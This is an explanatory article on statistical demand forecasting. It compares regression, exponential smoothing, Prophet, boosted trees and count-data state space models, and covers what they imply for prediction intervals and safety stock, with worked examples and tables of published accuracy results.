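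The tsmodels program can keep any number of the best models and weight them by AIC or by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which replaces AIC's penalty of 2k with k log n. Since the models forecast the same series, they tend to make similar errors. The program therefore estimates the correlation between their past errors and uses correlated shocks when it simulates future paths. Independent shocks would partly cancel in the average and make the combined intervals too narrow.

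More elaborate weights may not improve accuracy much. Montero-Manso and Scharth trained a network on simulated mixtures of ARIMA and exponential smoothing series so that it learned to combine the two types of model directly. They compared it with a simple average of forecasts from two other networks, one for each type. On six sets of yearly or quarterly competition data, the combined network had the lower error for 48% to 59% of the series in each set. Equal weights are hard to beat because they need no estimation, whereas errors in estimated weights can cancel out the benefit of favouring the better model.

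## Regression forecasts that ignore correlation over time

Exponential smoothing revises its forecasts after every error. Many businesses instead forecast with ordinary regression, which relates sales to the date, the season and planned events such as promotions. It treats the errors as independent from one period to the next. Regression makes good use of what the forecaster knows about the future, but it responds slowly to recent errors, and its prediction intervals are too narrow when errors tend to persist.

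### A regression on the calendar

The linear version is

y_t = d_0 + d_1 z_{1,t} + … + d_k z_{k,t} + u_t

The z terms are features, quantities the forecaster knows for each period. Using the period number as a feature gives a straight-line trend. A feature that equals 1 in December and 0 in other months gives a December effect, and a similar one can mark promotions. Other common features are prices, advertising and the number of trading days. The coefficients d are constant, and the errors u_t are independent with mean zero and equal variance.

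Forecasters usually choose the coefficients by least squares. *Forecasting* advises them to check that the residuals, the differences between the data and the fitted values, show no significant correlation over time. Accurate forecasts rarely require normally distributed residuals, and equal variance matters mostly for the prediction intervals.

A generalized linear model (GLM) uses the same weighted sum of features to set a parameter of another distribution. For sales counts, this is often the Poisson distribution, and the sum is the logarithm of expected sales. A promotion with a coefficient of 0.4 then multiplies expected sales by e^0.4, or about 1.49. Seeger and colleagues used a GLM as the starting point for their demand forecasts at Amazon, with features for the day of the week, the month, promotions, price changes and the days around each holiday.

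Given the features, an ordinary Poisson GLM treats sales in different periods as independent. The spread of a Poisson variable depends only on its mean, so a forecast with a mean of 100 has a standard deviation of 10 whether it is for next week or for a week a year from now.

### Smoothing with the corrections turned off

Setting α = β = γ = 0 in ETS(A,A,A) stops the shocks from changing the states. The slope stays at b_0, the level rises by b_0 every period, and each season keeps its starting effect. The model becomes

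y_t = ℓ_0 + b_0 t + s_{(t)} + ε_t

where s_{(t)} is the starting effect for the season of period t. This is a regression on time and seasonal indicators. The estimates are also the same, because maximum likelihood with additive errors amounts to least squares. The two approaches therefore differ only in whether the coefficients move as new data arrive.

In the earlier quarterly example, a surprise of 6 units raised all later forecasts. If all three smoothing parameters had been zero, the surprise would not have changed them.

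A forecaster who uses regression can refit it after each observation, but one new observation has little effect on the forecast when the series is long. For a straight line fitted to n points, the newest observation has a weight of 4/n in the next forecast and the oldest −2/n. With 100 points, these weights are 0.04 and −0.02, so the oldest observation has half as much influence as the newest. In simple exponential smoothing with α = 0.3, the newest has a weight of 0.3 and the oldest has practically none.

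Discounted least squares lies between the two. It fits the line to all the data but gives less weight to older errors. Gardner notes that in large samples this is equivalent to exponential smoothing. With a discount factor of 0.7, each period's squared error gets 0.7 times the weight of the next period's, and the fitted line gives the same forecasts as Holt's method with a level parameter of 0.51 and a slope parameter β of 0.09. As the discount factor approaches 1, both parameters approach zero and the fitted line approaches the ordinary regression line.

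### The width of the intervals

Let r be the standard deviation of the residuals around a straight line fitted to n points. If the errors are independent, the variance of the forecast error at horizon h is

r² [1 + 1/n + 12(n + h − (n + 1)/2)² / {n(n² − 1)}]

The 1 comes from the new error in the target period, the second term from uncertainty about the height of the line, and the third from uncertainty about its slope. With 100 points, the forecast standard deviation rises from 1.020r at one period ahead to only 1.027r at twelve. In the level model with α = 0.3, it rises from σ to 1.41σ over the same horizons, because part of every future shock stays in the level.

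These figures use different units. The innovation standard deviation σ measures one-step errors, after the level has adjusted to all earlier data. The residual standard deviation r measures distances from a single line fitted to the whole sample. If the level wanders, the residuals include some of its movement, which makes r larger than σ. Comparing 1.027 with 1.41 directly would therefore exaggerate the difference in width.

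Suppose the level model with α = 0.3 and σ = 10 generates 100 observations, and a forecaster fits a straight line to them. The residual standard deviation is then typically about 11.5. The next table compares the forecast standard deviation from the regression formula with the actual standard deviation of the line's forecast errors.

| | One period ahead | Twelve periods ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Level model, formula and actual | 10.0 | 14.1 |
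| Straight line, formula | 11.7 | 11.8 |
| Straight line, actual | 14.1 | 18.2 |

The regression line is less accurate than the level model at both horizons, and its formula understates the size of its errors. A nominal 95% interval would contain the outcome about 90% of the time one period ahead and 79% of the time twelve periods ahead.

The opposite error occurs if the series really does vary independently around a constant mean. A forecaster who fixes α at 0.3 then makes errors about 8% larger than necessary, because the level responds to noise. The level model's formula also overstates the standard deviation at twelve periods by 41%. With enough data, though, the fitted α would be close to zero and the two methods would give nearly the same results.

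Forecasters have argued about ignoring correlation over time since the early days of exponential smoothing. Brown derived forecast variances by assuming that the data followed, at least locally, a fixed function of time plus independent noise, and several later writers did the same. In 1989, Newbold and Bos called such assumptions "grossly inaccurate" and said that any amount of evidence supported this judgement. Gardner, whose work they had criticised, found it curious that they cited none of it. But they were right that there is no reason to discount older data if the noise around a fixed curve is independent.

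### Total demand and safety stock

Wrongly assuming that errors are independent is more harmful when a firm needs to forecast a total. For example, a shop that must wait 12 weeks for a delivery needs to know the likely range of total demand over that period. If the weekly errors are independent with standard deviation σ, their variances add, and the standard deviation of the total is σ√12, or about 3.46σ.

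In the level model, a shock in the first week changes sales in that week by its full size and raises expected sales in each of the next 11 weeks by α times its size. With α = 0.3 it adds 1 + 11 × 0.3 = 4.3 times its size to the total. A shock in the second week adds 4.0 times its size, and so on down to 1 for a shock in the last week. The variance of the total is therefore

σ²(4.3² + 4.0² + … + 1.3² + 1²) = 97.14σ²

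and the standard deviation is 9.86σ. For a total over h periods, the general formula is

σ √{h[1 + α(h − 1)(1 + α(2h − 1)/6)]}

In 1986, Johnston and Harrison derived this from a model with several shocks, and Snyder, Koehler and Ord later derived it from the one-shock model. The dispute over the number of shocks therefore does not matter here.

| Periods in the total | Independent errors | Level model, α = 0.1 | Level model, α = 0.3 |
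|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00σ | 1.00σ | 1.00σ |
| 3 | 1.73σ | 1.91σ | 2.29σ |
| 6 | 2.45σ | 3.09σ | 4.47σ |
| 12 | 3.46σ | 5.50σ | 9.86σ |

Gardner gives the same formula, but the comparison that follows it is wrong. He says that with α = 0.2 the correct standard deviation is more than twice the traditional estimate for two periods and almost four times the estimate for six. His formula gives ratios of 1.10 and 1.54. For the six-period figure, he seems to have compared the correct standard deviation with the one-period standard deviation instead of the traditional six-period estimate.

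Safety stock is the amount a firm holds above expected demand. If the shop expects to sell 100 units a week and σ is 10, it expects to sell 1,200 units in the 12 weeks before the delivery. To cover demand with a probability of 95%, it needs safety stock equal to 1.645 standard deviations of total demand over those weeks. This is 57 units with independent errors and 162 with the level model. If the level model is right, a shop with 57 units of safety stock would run out before the delivery 28% of the time instead of 5%.

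The larger residual standard deviation of a regression does not solve this problem, because using 11.5 instead of 10 raises the safety stock only from 57 to about 65 units. Allowing for uncertainty about the coefficients helps a little more, because an error in the line affects all 12 weeks in the same direction. For a line fitted to 100 points, this raises the standard deviation of the total from 3.46r to 4.34r.

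The extra 105 units cost money, so it matters whether the correlation is real. A forecaster can check by adding up the past weekly forecast errors within each of many 12-week periods. If the standard deviation of these sums is much more than 3.46 times that of the weekly errors, the errors are not independent.

### Recent data and long horizons

Seeger and colleagues say that GLM forecasters work reasonably well but have two important drawbacks. They lack continuity over time, so even simple smoothing can beat a carefully tuned GLM at short horizons. They also ignore correlation over time, and their forecast distributions are too narrow and do not widen with the horizon. Seeger and colleagues consider the second drawback more important because automatic ordering depends on the upper part of the distribution.

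One series of hourly electricity use, from a collection covering 370 customers, illustrates how fixed seasonal coefficients behave. Two versions of a model used 120 hours for training and forecast the next 120. The version that represented the hour of the day with fixed features learned the average use at each hour over the five training days. The other version used seasonal states, and its forecasts reflected the most recent days.

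Suppose, for example, that electricity use at 8 a.m. was 10, 10, 10, 16 and 16 kilowatts over five days. A fixed effect gives the average, 12.4. A seasonal state that starts at 10 and has γ = 0.5 rises to 13 after the fourth day and 14.5 after the fifth. The state gives the better forecast if the change lasts, but the average is better if the two high readings were accidental.

The illustration plots a single series, chosen to make this point, and gives no error figures. It shows how adaptation can improve forecasts but does not measure how often it does. The five days of training data also do not cover a full week, so the test period included days of the week that neither version had been trained on.

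The M1 competition provides broader evidence. Its regression method fitted a straight line to each series. Montero-Manso and Scharth reprint the median absolute percentage errors for all 1,001 series.

| Method | h = 1 | h = 2 | h = 4 | h = 6 | h = 8 | h = 12 | h = 15 | h = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression | 9.0 | 9.9 | 10.8 | 12.2 | 11.7 | 12.6 | 13.1 | 14.1 |
| Simple smoothing | 6.0 | 8.2 | 10.5 | 12.5 | 11.1 | 11.3 | 13.4 | 14.9 |
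| Holt's method | 6.1 | 7.2 | 8.9 | 11.4 | 11.5 | 11.3 | 14.2 | 17.2 |
| Regression, seasonally adjusted | 7.8 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 10.9 | 12.6 | 11.9 |
| Simple smoothing, seasonally adjusted | 4.7 | 6.2 | 8.2 | 10.5 | 10.0 | 10.3 | 12.1 | 12.5 |

One period ahead, regression had a median error of 9.0%, compared with 6.0% for both simple smoothing and repeating the last observation. At 18 periods ahead, regression was slightly better than simple smoothing, at 14.1% against 14.9%, and clearly better than Holt's method, at 17.2%. A slope estimated from the whole series is steadier than one that follows recent changes, which helps most at long horizons.

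Regression's advantage at long horizons depends on the data and the error measure, however. With seasonally adjusted data, simple smoothing was better at every horizon in the table except 18. The mix of series also changes with the horizon. Yearly series stop at horizon 6 and quarterly ones at 8, so the last three columns contain only monthly data. Mean errors, which a few very bad forecasts can dominate, were far worse for regression at long horizons. A straight line seems to do well on a typical series but very badly on some, probably those whose trend changed.

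### Promotions, prices and holidays

The M1 methods could use only the past values of each series. The case for regression is much stronger when the forecaster knows about future events, such as a promotion next month. Plain exponential smoothing cannot account for that promotion in advance, and the effect of the last promotion distorts its forecasts.

Suppose a product normally sells 100 units a week, and a one-week promotion raises sales to 160. With α = 0.3, the level rises by 18, so the forecast for the next ordinary week is 118. The excess then shrinks by 30% a week, to 12.6, 8.8 and so on. In total, the excess adds up to 60 units, the full size of the promotion effect. A smaller α spreads the excess over more weeks but does not change the total. A regression with a promotion feature attributes the 60 units to the promotion and leaves the other forecasts almost unchanged.

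Regression can also estimate the effect of a price that the firm has never charged. If both sales and price are in logarithms and the price coefficient is −2, a 10% price cut raises expected sales by 23%. Regression also suits holidays such as Easter, which fall in different weeks each year, because a seasonal state tied to a fixed week would be updated in the wrong week.

These benefits depend on knowing the future values of the features. The calendar is known in advance and a firm can plan its own prices, but the weather three months from now is unknown. The data must also contain enough similar events to estimate each effect. If a firm cuts prices only when sales are weak, the price coefficient will mix the effect of the price cut with the effect of the weak demand that prompted it.

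The argument for regression at long horizons also depends more on the features it can include than on fitting a straight line. A smoothing model fitted to less than a year of daily sales cannot estimate the effect of Christmas from that data, but a regression can use a holiday effect estimated from other years or other products.

### Regressors inside a smoothing model

A forecaster does not have to choose between known events and recent errors. An innovation state space model can include both by adding the regression terms to the observation equation:

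y_t = w′x_{t-1} + d′z_t + ε_t

The state equation does not change, but the shock is now the part of the observation that neither the states nor the features predicted. If the model predicts that a promotion will raise sales from 100 to 160 and actual sales are 165, the shock is 5 and the level rises by only 1.5. Seeger and colleagues combine a GLM with exponential smoothing in this way, except that they use separate noise for the counts.

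If the coefficients and future features are known, the added terms change the point forecasts but not the forecast variance, which still grows as it does without them. The standard deviation of total demand over 12 weeks is again 9.86σ when α = 0.3. Uncertainty about a coefficient adds to the variance. If σ is 10 and the standard error of the promotion effect is 8, the forecast standard deviation for a promotion next week is √(100 + 64), or 12.8.

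Svetunkov points out that pure regression also fits the one-shock form. The coefficients become states, the features go into w, and the corresponding entries of g are zero. Positive entries let the coefficients change over time. His adam() function offers both versions. A promotion coefficient should change only in weeks with a promotion, since other weeks contain no information about it.

Including the event in the model works better than correcting the forecast afterwards. If a manager adds 60 units to the published forecast but not to the smoothing method's own forecast, the method's error is still 60 and its level rises by 18. Gardner reports that Williams and Miller recommended putting such adjustments into the forecast equation for this reason, and found this more accurate when the event went roughly as planned. For recurring events, Carreno and Madinaveitia extended Holt's method with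 an index that works like a seasonal factor.

Regression with ARIMA errors keeps the regression equation but lets the errors follow an ARIMA process instead of assuming they are independent. With ARIMA(0,1,1) errors, the error term is a level plus a new shock, so the model is identical to ETS(A,N,N) with regressors.

Other choices let the effect of a shock fade. In a first-order autoregressive model, each error equals ρ times the previous one plus a new shock:

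u_t = ρu_{t-1} + ε_t

If ρ = 0.7 and the latest observation is 10 units above the regression line, the first forecast is 7 units above the line, the second is 4.9, and the twelfth is 0.1. The forecast standard deviation rises from σ and levels off at 1.40σ. Yet the standard deviation of total demand over 12 periods is 9.64σ, almost as large as in the level model. Even temporary correlation can therefore make a large difference to safety stock.

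Correlated errors also affect the coefficients. Montero-Manso and Scharth warn that ignoring them can lead to incorrect estimates, biased standard errors and invalid tests. For calendar features, which do not depend on past sales, the estimates remain unbiased but are less precise than they could be. The standard errors can be much too small for features that change slowly, such as a trend, so a firm may conclude that a long advertising campaign worked when sales were merely drifting upwards.

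### Lagged sales in boosted trees

A regression can also use recent sales, called lags, as features. With the last ten observations as features and coefficients of 0.3, 0.21, 0.147 and so on, it almost reproduces simple exponential smoothing with α = 0.3. The data determine the coefficients, so they do not have to decline geometrically.

Many retail forecasters feed lags, prices and calendar features into boosted trees, using programs such as LightGBM and XGBoost. These models add up many small decision trees, each fitted to reduce the errors left by the earlier ones. They can capture interactions that the forecaster hasn't specified, such as a price cut working better in December or for a product that already sells well. But an ordinary tree predicts from averages of past outcomes, so it cannot continue a trend beyond the range of its training data unless the forecaster first removes the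 trend.

Lagged sales are harder to use as features when forecasting more than one period ahead, because the forecast for the week after next requires next week's sales, which are not yet known. The forecaster can substitute forecasts for the missing sales or use only lags at least as long as the horizon. Substituting point forecasts omits the uncertainty that shocks in the intervening weeks would add. To get realistic intervals for a total, the forecaster needs to simulate each week's sales with a random error and use the simulated value in the next week's features, much as a state space model updates its states along a simulated path.

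*Foundation Models for Demand Forecasting via Dual-Strategy Ensembling* (2025) reports that tree models, especially the boosted-tree method LightGBM, dominated the leaderboard of the M5 retail sales competition, typically with lagged sales as features. It also describes models that deliberately leave out past sales and use only calendar and price features. These cope better with new products and promotion-driven sales, where lags are missing or misleading.

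In *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting* (2025), XGBoost had the lowest errors, closely followed by LightGBM, and both generally beat neural networks. One method of filling in missing data gave LightGBM a severe upward bias. These results support trees over neural networks for such retail data, but they do not show how much of the accuracy came from the lags and how much from the trees.

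*Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain* (2026) reports more detailed results from four public data sets. LightGBM was clearly more accurate than a competing "world model" on most data sets for heavily promoted products, fast sellers and products with long histories. In one data set, it was also more accurate in weeks with price cuts. The world model was clearly more accurate on six of nine data sets for products with short histories. For forecasts a year ahead, an average of models was the most accurate on five of seven data sets, and LightGBM was the most accurate on the other two. No model was the most accurate in every case, and the paper advises retailers to repeat the comparison on their own data.

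### Prophet

Prophet, an open-source program from Facebook, is probably the best-known forecaster that treats errors as independent. Taylor and Letham (2017), in *Forecasting at Scale*, describe the model as

y(t) = g(t) + s(t) + h(t) + ε_t

where g is the trend, s the seasonal pattern and h the effect of holidays. They call this curve fitting and accept that it gives up some advantages of models that account for dependence over time. In return, it fits quickly, tolerates missing data and has settings that analysts without training in time series can understand.

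Their motivating example was the daily number of events that users created on Facebook. Automatic exponential smoothing captured the weekly cycle but missed the yearly one, and all four automatic methods overreacted to the dip at the end of the year. The example covers one series and three forecast dates. Its results also depend on the models chosen, since a smoothing model with holiday regressors could have anticipated the dip.

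Prophet's trend is usually a series of straight lines joined at changepoints, the dates when the slope changes. The program simulates future changepoints because a fixed final slope would give intervals that hardly widen. If the history has S changepoints in T periods, each future period contains one with probability S/T. The program draws each change in slope from a Laplace distribution, which is symmetric with a sharp peak at zero, and sets the distribution's scale λ to the average size of past changes.

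The resulting variance has a familiar form. A Laplace variable with scale λ has variance 2λ², so the slope gains an average variance of 2λ²S/T per period. Over h periods, this adds

(2λ²S/T) × h(h − 1)(2h − 1)/6

to the forecast variance. This is the same growth as in Holt's model with α = 0 and β²σ² = 2λ²S/T.

Suppose 1,000 days of data contain 25 changepoints, each changing the slope up or down by an average of 0.1 units per day, and the daily noise has a standard deviation of 10. The forecast standard deviation is 10.0 after a week, 10.2 after 30 days and 90 after a year. The simulated slope changes hardly affect the intervals for the first month but later account for most of their width. They also don't make the forecast start near the latest observations. The last few errors have little effect on the forecast unless the program fits a new bend in the trend.

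Taylor and Letham consider it a strong assumption that the trend will keep changing as often and as much as before, so they do not expect the forecast intervals to have exact coverage. Facebook's *prophet forecasting at scale* (2017) adds that the default intervals leave out uncertainty about the seasonal and holiday effects. Including it requires a slower sampling procedure.

*NeuralProphet* (2021) introduced a successor to Prophet that can use lags, and its tests showed that ignoring recent errors made forecasts much less accurate. One step ahead, Prophet had an average error score of 8.54, much worse than repeating the last value. NeuralProphet scored 8.49 without lags, 0.83 with one lag and 0.62 with 30 lags. The versions with lags were still better 60 steps ahead. The developers were testing their own program, but comparing it with and without lags isolates the effect of recent data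 unusually well.

*Merlion* (2021), a paper on a forecasting library, also found that exponential smoothing (ETS) was more accurate than Prophet on most of the M4 competition data it tested. It measured accuracy by symmetric percentage error, which divides each error by the average size of the forecast and the actual value. In three groups of series, the mean error was 14.3, 11.1 and 16.4 for ETS, compared with 20.6, 24.5 and 30.2 for Prophet. On hourly series, Prophet did better, with 18.1 against 43.0 for ETS, so assuming independent errors can do less harm than modelling the seasonal pattern poorly.

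Share prices are an especially poor match for Prophet. In *Prophet as a Reproducible Forecasting Framework*, Shapiro and Panvelwala (2026) included Tesla's daily share price as a test case where they did not expect Prophet to beat specialised models. A share price behaves much like a random walk, so the latest price contains nearly all the useful information, and a smooth curve through past prices discards most of it. Their other example, retail sales, has regular patterns that a curve can capture.

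## Count data and models trained on many series

Many products in a large online shop sell nothing on most days and then several units at once. Forecasters call this intermittent demand, and a normal distribution describes it badly. Suppose a product sells nothing on 80% of days and one unit on 10%. On the remaining 10%, it sells two units plus a Poisson-distributed number with a mean of 3. Daily sales then average 0.6 units, with a standard deviation of 1.6. The next table compares this pattern with a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation, and with a Poisson distribution with the same mean.

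| | Actual pattern | Normal | Poisson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of negative sales | 0 | 35% | 0 |
| Chance of no sales | 80% | 0 | 55% |
| Chance of five units or more | 5.8% | 0.3% | 0.04% |
| 90th percentile | 1 | 2.6 | 2 |
| 99th percentile | 7 | 4.3 | 3 |

A shop that used the normal distribution to set its stock would hold more than it needs to meet demand on 90% of days, but less than it needs to meet demand on 99%. The Poisson distribution rules out negative sales, but it predicts too few days without sales and almost no bursts of sales.

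### Hidden states behind the counts

Seeger and colleagues kept the innovation model for a hidden quantity f_t and added a separate distribution for the observed count:

f_t = w′x_{t-1} + d′z_t

x_t = F x_{t-1} + g ε_t

y_t ~ Poisson with mean λ(f_t)

Here ε_t has variance 1, so g alone sets the size of the changes in the states. The regression term d′z_t is the original GLM, which on its own gives forecast distributions that are too narrow. The function λ converts f_t, which can be negative, into a positive expected count.

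A single shock ε_t still drives all the states, but it does not enter the current observation, which gets its randomness from the Poisson draw. Each period therefore now has two sources of randomness. With normal noise in place of the Poisson draw, the level-only version would be the structural local level model. The parameter α, previously a share of the forecast error, becomes the standard deviation of the level's movements.

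The forecaster can therefore no longer recover the shock by subtraction. A sale of three units has a probability of 6% if the expected count is 1 and 14% if it is 5, so a single observation is not enough to determine the expected count. The current states remain uncertain even when the parameters and starting states are known.

Seeger and colleagues split each day's sales into three stages, each with its own hidden series, to allow for long runs of zeros and occasional bursts. The first stage gives the probability of no sales. If there are sales, the second gives the probability of exactly one unit. Otherwise, sales are two units plus a Poisson number whose mean depends on the third hidden series. The product in the table follows this scheme, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and a Poisson mean of 3. The program fits the stages separately. On a day without sales, the second and third hidden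 series still change, but there is no data for them.

### Fitting by repeated smoothing

The likelihood of the counts is an average over every path that the hidden states could have taken. For normal observations this average has an exact formula, but for counts it does not. Seeger and colleagues approximate it in a loop:

1. For the current parameters, find the most probable path of the hidden states.
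2. Use the curvature around that path to approximate the likelihood.
3. Change the parameters to raise the likelihood, and return to step 1.

The first step uses Newton's method. Let φ_t(f) be minus the log probability of the count y_t when the hidden value is f. Near the current guess f_t, the program replaces φ_t with a parabola that has the same slope and curvature. This amounts to replacing the count with a normal observation that has

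value f_t − φ_t′(f_t)/φ_t″(f_t) and variance 1/φ_t″(f_t)

With normal observations, a Kalman smoother finds the best path exactly. It runs the Kalman filter, then makes a backward pass that uses later data to revise the estimates of earlier states. The program then builds new parabolas around the best path and repeats the calculation until the path stops changing.

For example, suppose that in one period the expected count is e^f, the hidden value f has prior mean 0 and variance 1, and the observed count is 3. Starting from f = 0, the substitute observation is 2 with variance 1. It gets the same weight as the prior mean of 0, so the new value of f is 1. The next two rounds give 0.807 and 0.792, where the value settles. This raises the estimated expected count from 1 to e^0.792, or about 2.2.

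Step 2 is Laplace's method, which approximates the distribution of the hidden values with a normal distribution that has the same peak and curvature. In the one-period example, it gives a probability of 0.0805 for a count of 3, compared with 0.0807 from numerical integration. Seeger and colleagues simulated the exact distribution of several hidden variables for a Poisson model and found it close to bell-shaped.

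Each smoothing pass takes time proportional to the length of the series, whereas solving the Newton step with general matrix methods takes time proportional to the cube of the length. On about 1,500 items, Newton's method converged reliably, but a general-purpose optimiser failed to find the best path with reasonable accuracy in acceptable time. Calculating how the likelihood changes with the parameters requires only one more smoothing pass, however many parameters there are.

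The choice of λ caused more trouble than the algorithm. With λ = e^f, forecasts beyond the short term failed completely and reached enormous values around holidays. The function log(1 + e^f) grows much more slowly, but it is almost straight when f is large. If several big sales push f to 25 and the Poisson count then drops to zero, the substitute observation has a variance of e^25, about 72 billion, and rounding errors ruin the calculation. Seeger and colleagues added a slight bend to the function, which limits this variance to about 50. The median fitting time was then 1.1 to 1.3 seconds per item and stage, and the longest was 10.4 seconds.

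To forecast, the program draws the current states from their approximate distribution, then draws future shocks and a count for each period. The simulated sales are whole numbers and never negative. Their spread includes uncertainty about the current states, which the variance formula for one-shock models omits.

The same method can skip days when an item was out of stock. In one example, ordinary fitting treated the zeros during a stockout as a lack of demand, and the forecast fell to zero. Dropping those days removed the bias and widened the forecast distribution while the item was unavailable. If an item was available for only part of a day, the program gives that day's count proportionally less weight. This discards the information that demand was at least as high as sales, which Pedregal and colleagues use in their capped-sales model. Stockouts also distort the estimated spread. In their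 simulations with a cap of 90, ordinary ETS estimated the standard deviation at about 8 instead of 20.

### The retail study

Seeger and colleagues tested the model on two sets of daily sales from Amazon. The smaller set contained 39,700 items with fast or medium sales, and 46% of its daily figures were zero. The larger set added slow-moving products, which brought the total to 534,884 items and the share of zeros to 83%. They compared versions of the model, with and without features, against Gaussian ETS and a smoothing model based on the negative binomial, a count distribution whose variance exceeds its mean.

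The accuracy measure is quantile loss. For a 90% quantile forecast, each unit by which sales exceed the forecast adds nine times as much to the loss as each unit by which they fall short. For the 50% quantile, the two add the same amount. The table shows losses relative to the negative binomial model, so a value below 1 means a lower loss than that model's.

| Items, quantile and period | Gaussian ETS | Hidden states, no features | Hidden states with features |
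|---|---|---|---|
| 39,700, 90%, total for the first 56 days | 0.99 | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| 39,700, 90%, total for 84 days, starting after 21 | 0.75 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| 39,700, 90%, single weeks over 33 weeks | 1.13 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| 39,700, 50%, single weeks over 33 weeks | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| 534,884, 90%, total for the first 56 days | – | 1.11 | 0.95 |
| 534,884, 90%, total for 84 days, starting after 21 | – | 1.03 | 0.86 |
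| 534,884, 90%, single weeks over 33 weeks | – | 0.99 | 0.89 |

The version with features had the lowest loss in every row, with its largest advantage during the Christmas peak. ETS could not run on the larger set. On the smaller set, it almost matched the best model at the 90% quantile of the 84-day totals, but at the 50% quantile it had the highest loss of the four, 1.10 compared with 0.84 for the best. Its wide distributions may therefore have covered the Christmas peak by accident.

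Without features, the hidden-state model was about as accurate overall as the negative binomial model. Over the first 56 days, it was worse at the 90% quantile, but at the 50% quantile it was slightly better on the smaller data set (relative loss 0.95) and equal on the larger one. On a third data set, monthly demand for 19,874 car parts, the negative binomial model beat ETS and the hidden-state model on every measure. At the 90% quantile over the first two months, ETS had a relative loss of 1.04 and the hidden-state model 1.08.

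The study gives good evidence that holiday and price features help, but little evidence that the hidden states do. The negative binomial model had no features, and the comparison did not include a plain GLM, so the study cannot show how much the hidden states would add to a regression with the same features.

### Count models with exact states

The negative binomial rival, which Snyder and two co-authors had proposed in 2012, needs no Laplace approximation. Its expected count follows a smoothing rule with a pull towards the long-run average μ̄:

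μ_t = α y_{t-1} + θ μ̄ + (1 − α − θ) μ_{t-1}

Given the parameters and a starting value, each μ_t is an exact function of past sales, as in the one-shock models, so a single pass through the data gives the likelihood. With α = 0.1, θ = 0.05 and an average of 0.6, a sale of five units raises the expected count from 0.6 to 1.04. If nothing sells in the next two periods, it falls to 0.91 and then 0.81. Without the pull towards the average, the expected count in a long simulation would eventually fall to zero, as the level does in ETS(M,N,N).

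Another approach builds on J. D. Croston's 1972 method, which separates how often customers buy from how much they buy. Svetunkov and John Boylan extended it to a full state space model, iETS, in 2023. Each observation is the product of an occurrence, which is 0 or 1, and a positive demand size, and each part has its own multiplicative smoothing model. The drawback is that only periods with sales contain information about size, so 84 months of data with 90% zeros provide only about eight sizes for estimation.

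*fable.intermittent* (Damato, Zambon and colleagues, 2026) introduced a model that links the two parts. It smooths expected demand and the probability of a sale separately, then chooses a Tweedie distribution that matches both. A Tweedie variable is the sum of a Poisson number of gamma variables, so it can be exactly zero or any positive amount. If expected demand is 0.6, the probability of a sale is 0.2 and the Tweedie power is 1.5, the variance is 3.2, compared with 0.6 for a Poisson variable with the same mean.

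They compared this Tweedie model with ten others on four data sets. It and the negative binomial smoothing model did best overall, but a fixed distribution, such as the histogram of past sales, was hard to beat on short or very sparse series. For Royal Air Force spare parts, where 90% of monthly figures were zero, the scaled errors of the mean forecasts were 0.702 for the Tweedie model, 0.704 for the negative binomial and 0.703 for the histogram. On 280 daily Walmart series, with 51% zeros, the errors were 0.830, 0.835 and 0.899 respectively. But the histogram gave the best 99.5% quantiles of the three for Walmart, so smoothing the mean does not guarantee accurate forecasts of the upper tail.

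Gaussian methods do poorly even when zeros are less common. Damato and colleagues forecast sales of 118 pasta products, which were zero on 24% of days, along with the brand totals and the overall total. Using ETS for all 123 series gave an average loss of 0.568 at the 75% quantile. Switching to the Tweedie model for the individual products reduced it to 0.433.

*Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) found that iETS was about as accurate as the histogram on simulated intermittent demand and significantly more accurate than TimesFM-3, a large pretrained network from Google. For 791 of 797 series, iETS selected a constant probability of a sale, which was correct because the simulated demand was independent from one period to the next. The result provides little evidence about products whose demand grows or fades.

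### A network that sets the parameters

All these models rely mostly on a product's own history, which is a weakness when that history is short. Seeger and colleagues acknowledged this for new and slow-moving items. One remedy is a global model, which learns one set of weights from many series.

In *Deep State Space Models for Time Series Forecasting* (2018), Rangapuram, Seeger and colleagues trained a recurrent neural network to supply the parameters of a state space model. A recurrent network processes a sequence one period at a time and carries information forward from earlier periods. This one takes features of each series, such as the product category, the price and the day of the week. It outputs the distribution of the starting states and, for each period, the regression term and the sizes of the state shocks and observation noise. A Kalman filter then computes the likelihood of the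 series, and training adjusts the network's weights to raise the total likelihood of all series.

Past sales affect the forecast only through the filter's estimate of the states, not as inputs to the network, so missing observations cause no difficulty. The network runs once per forecast, however many sample paths the forecaster draws, whereas DeepAR, a recurrent network that takes past sales as inputs, has to run again for every path. The article uses the same symbol for the observation noise and the state shock, as in a one-shock model, but its simulation steps draw them separately.

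Rangapuram and colleagues reported the following quantile losses. Each cell gives the loss for the 50% quantile, then the 90% quantile.

| Data | ETS | DeepAR | Deep state space model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly electricity, 2 weeks of training | 0.121 / 0.101 | 0.153 / 0.147 | 0.087 / 0.050 |
| Hourly electricity, 4 weeks | 0.130 / 0.110 | 0.125 / 0.080 | 0.085 / 0.057 |
| Hourly traffic, 2 weeks | 0.621 / 0.650 | 0.177 / 0.153 | 0.168 / 0.117 |
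| Hourly traffic, 3 weeks | 0.509 / 0.529 | 0.126 / 0.096 | 0.170 / 0.113 |
| Monthly car parts | 1.639 / 1.009 | 1.273 / 1.086 | 1.470 / 0.935 |
| Monthly tourism | 0.093 / 0.054 | 0.107 / 0.059 | 0.138 / 0.067 |

Two weeks of data were enough for the deep state space model because its daily and weekly cycles were built in, whereas DeepAR had to learn them. The article suggests that ETS did worse on the hourly data because it could not share patterns across series, but a standard ETS model also has only one seasonal cycle, so it could not represent both the daily and weekly cycles. On the monthly tourism data, where one cycle is enough, ETS had the lowest losses of the three models.

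The deep state space model returned to normally distributed observations, even for the car parts data. *Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (2020), a survey, called this a major limitation. Another survey, *Deep Learning-based Approaches for State Space Models* (2024), describes the method as an ordinary linear Gaussian model whose parameters vary over time and come from a neural network. Recent tests on intermittent demand have left the method out, which is more a sign of low popularity than of poor accuracy. *Accuracy Is Not Service* (2026), for example, covers 38 methods, including DeepAR and four pretrained networks, but not this one.

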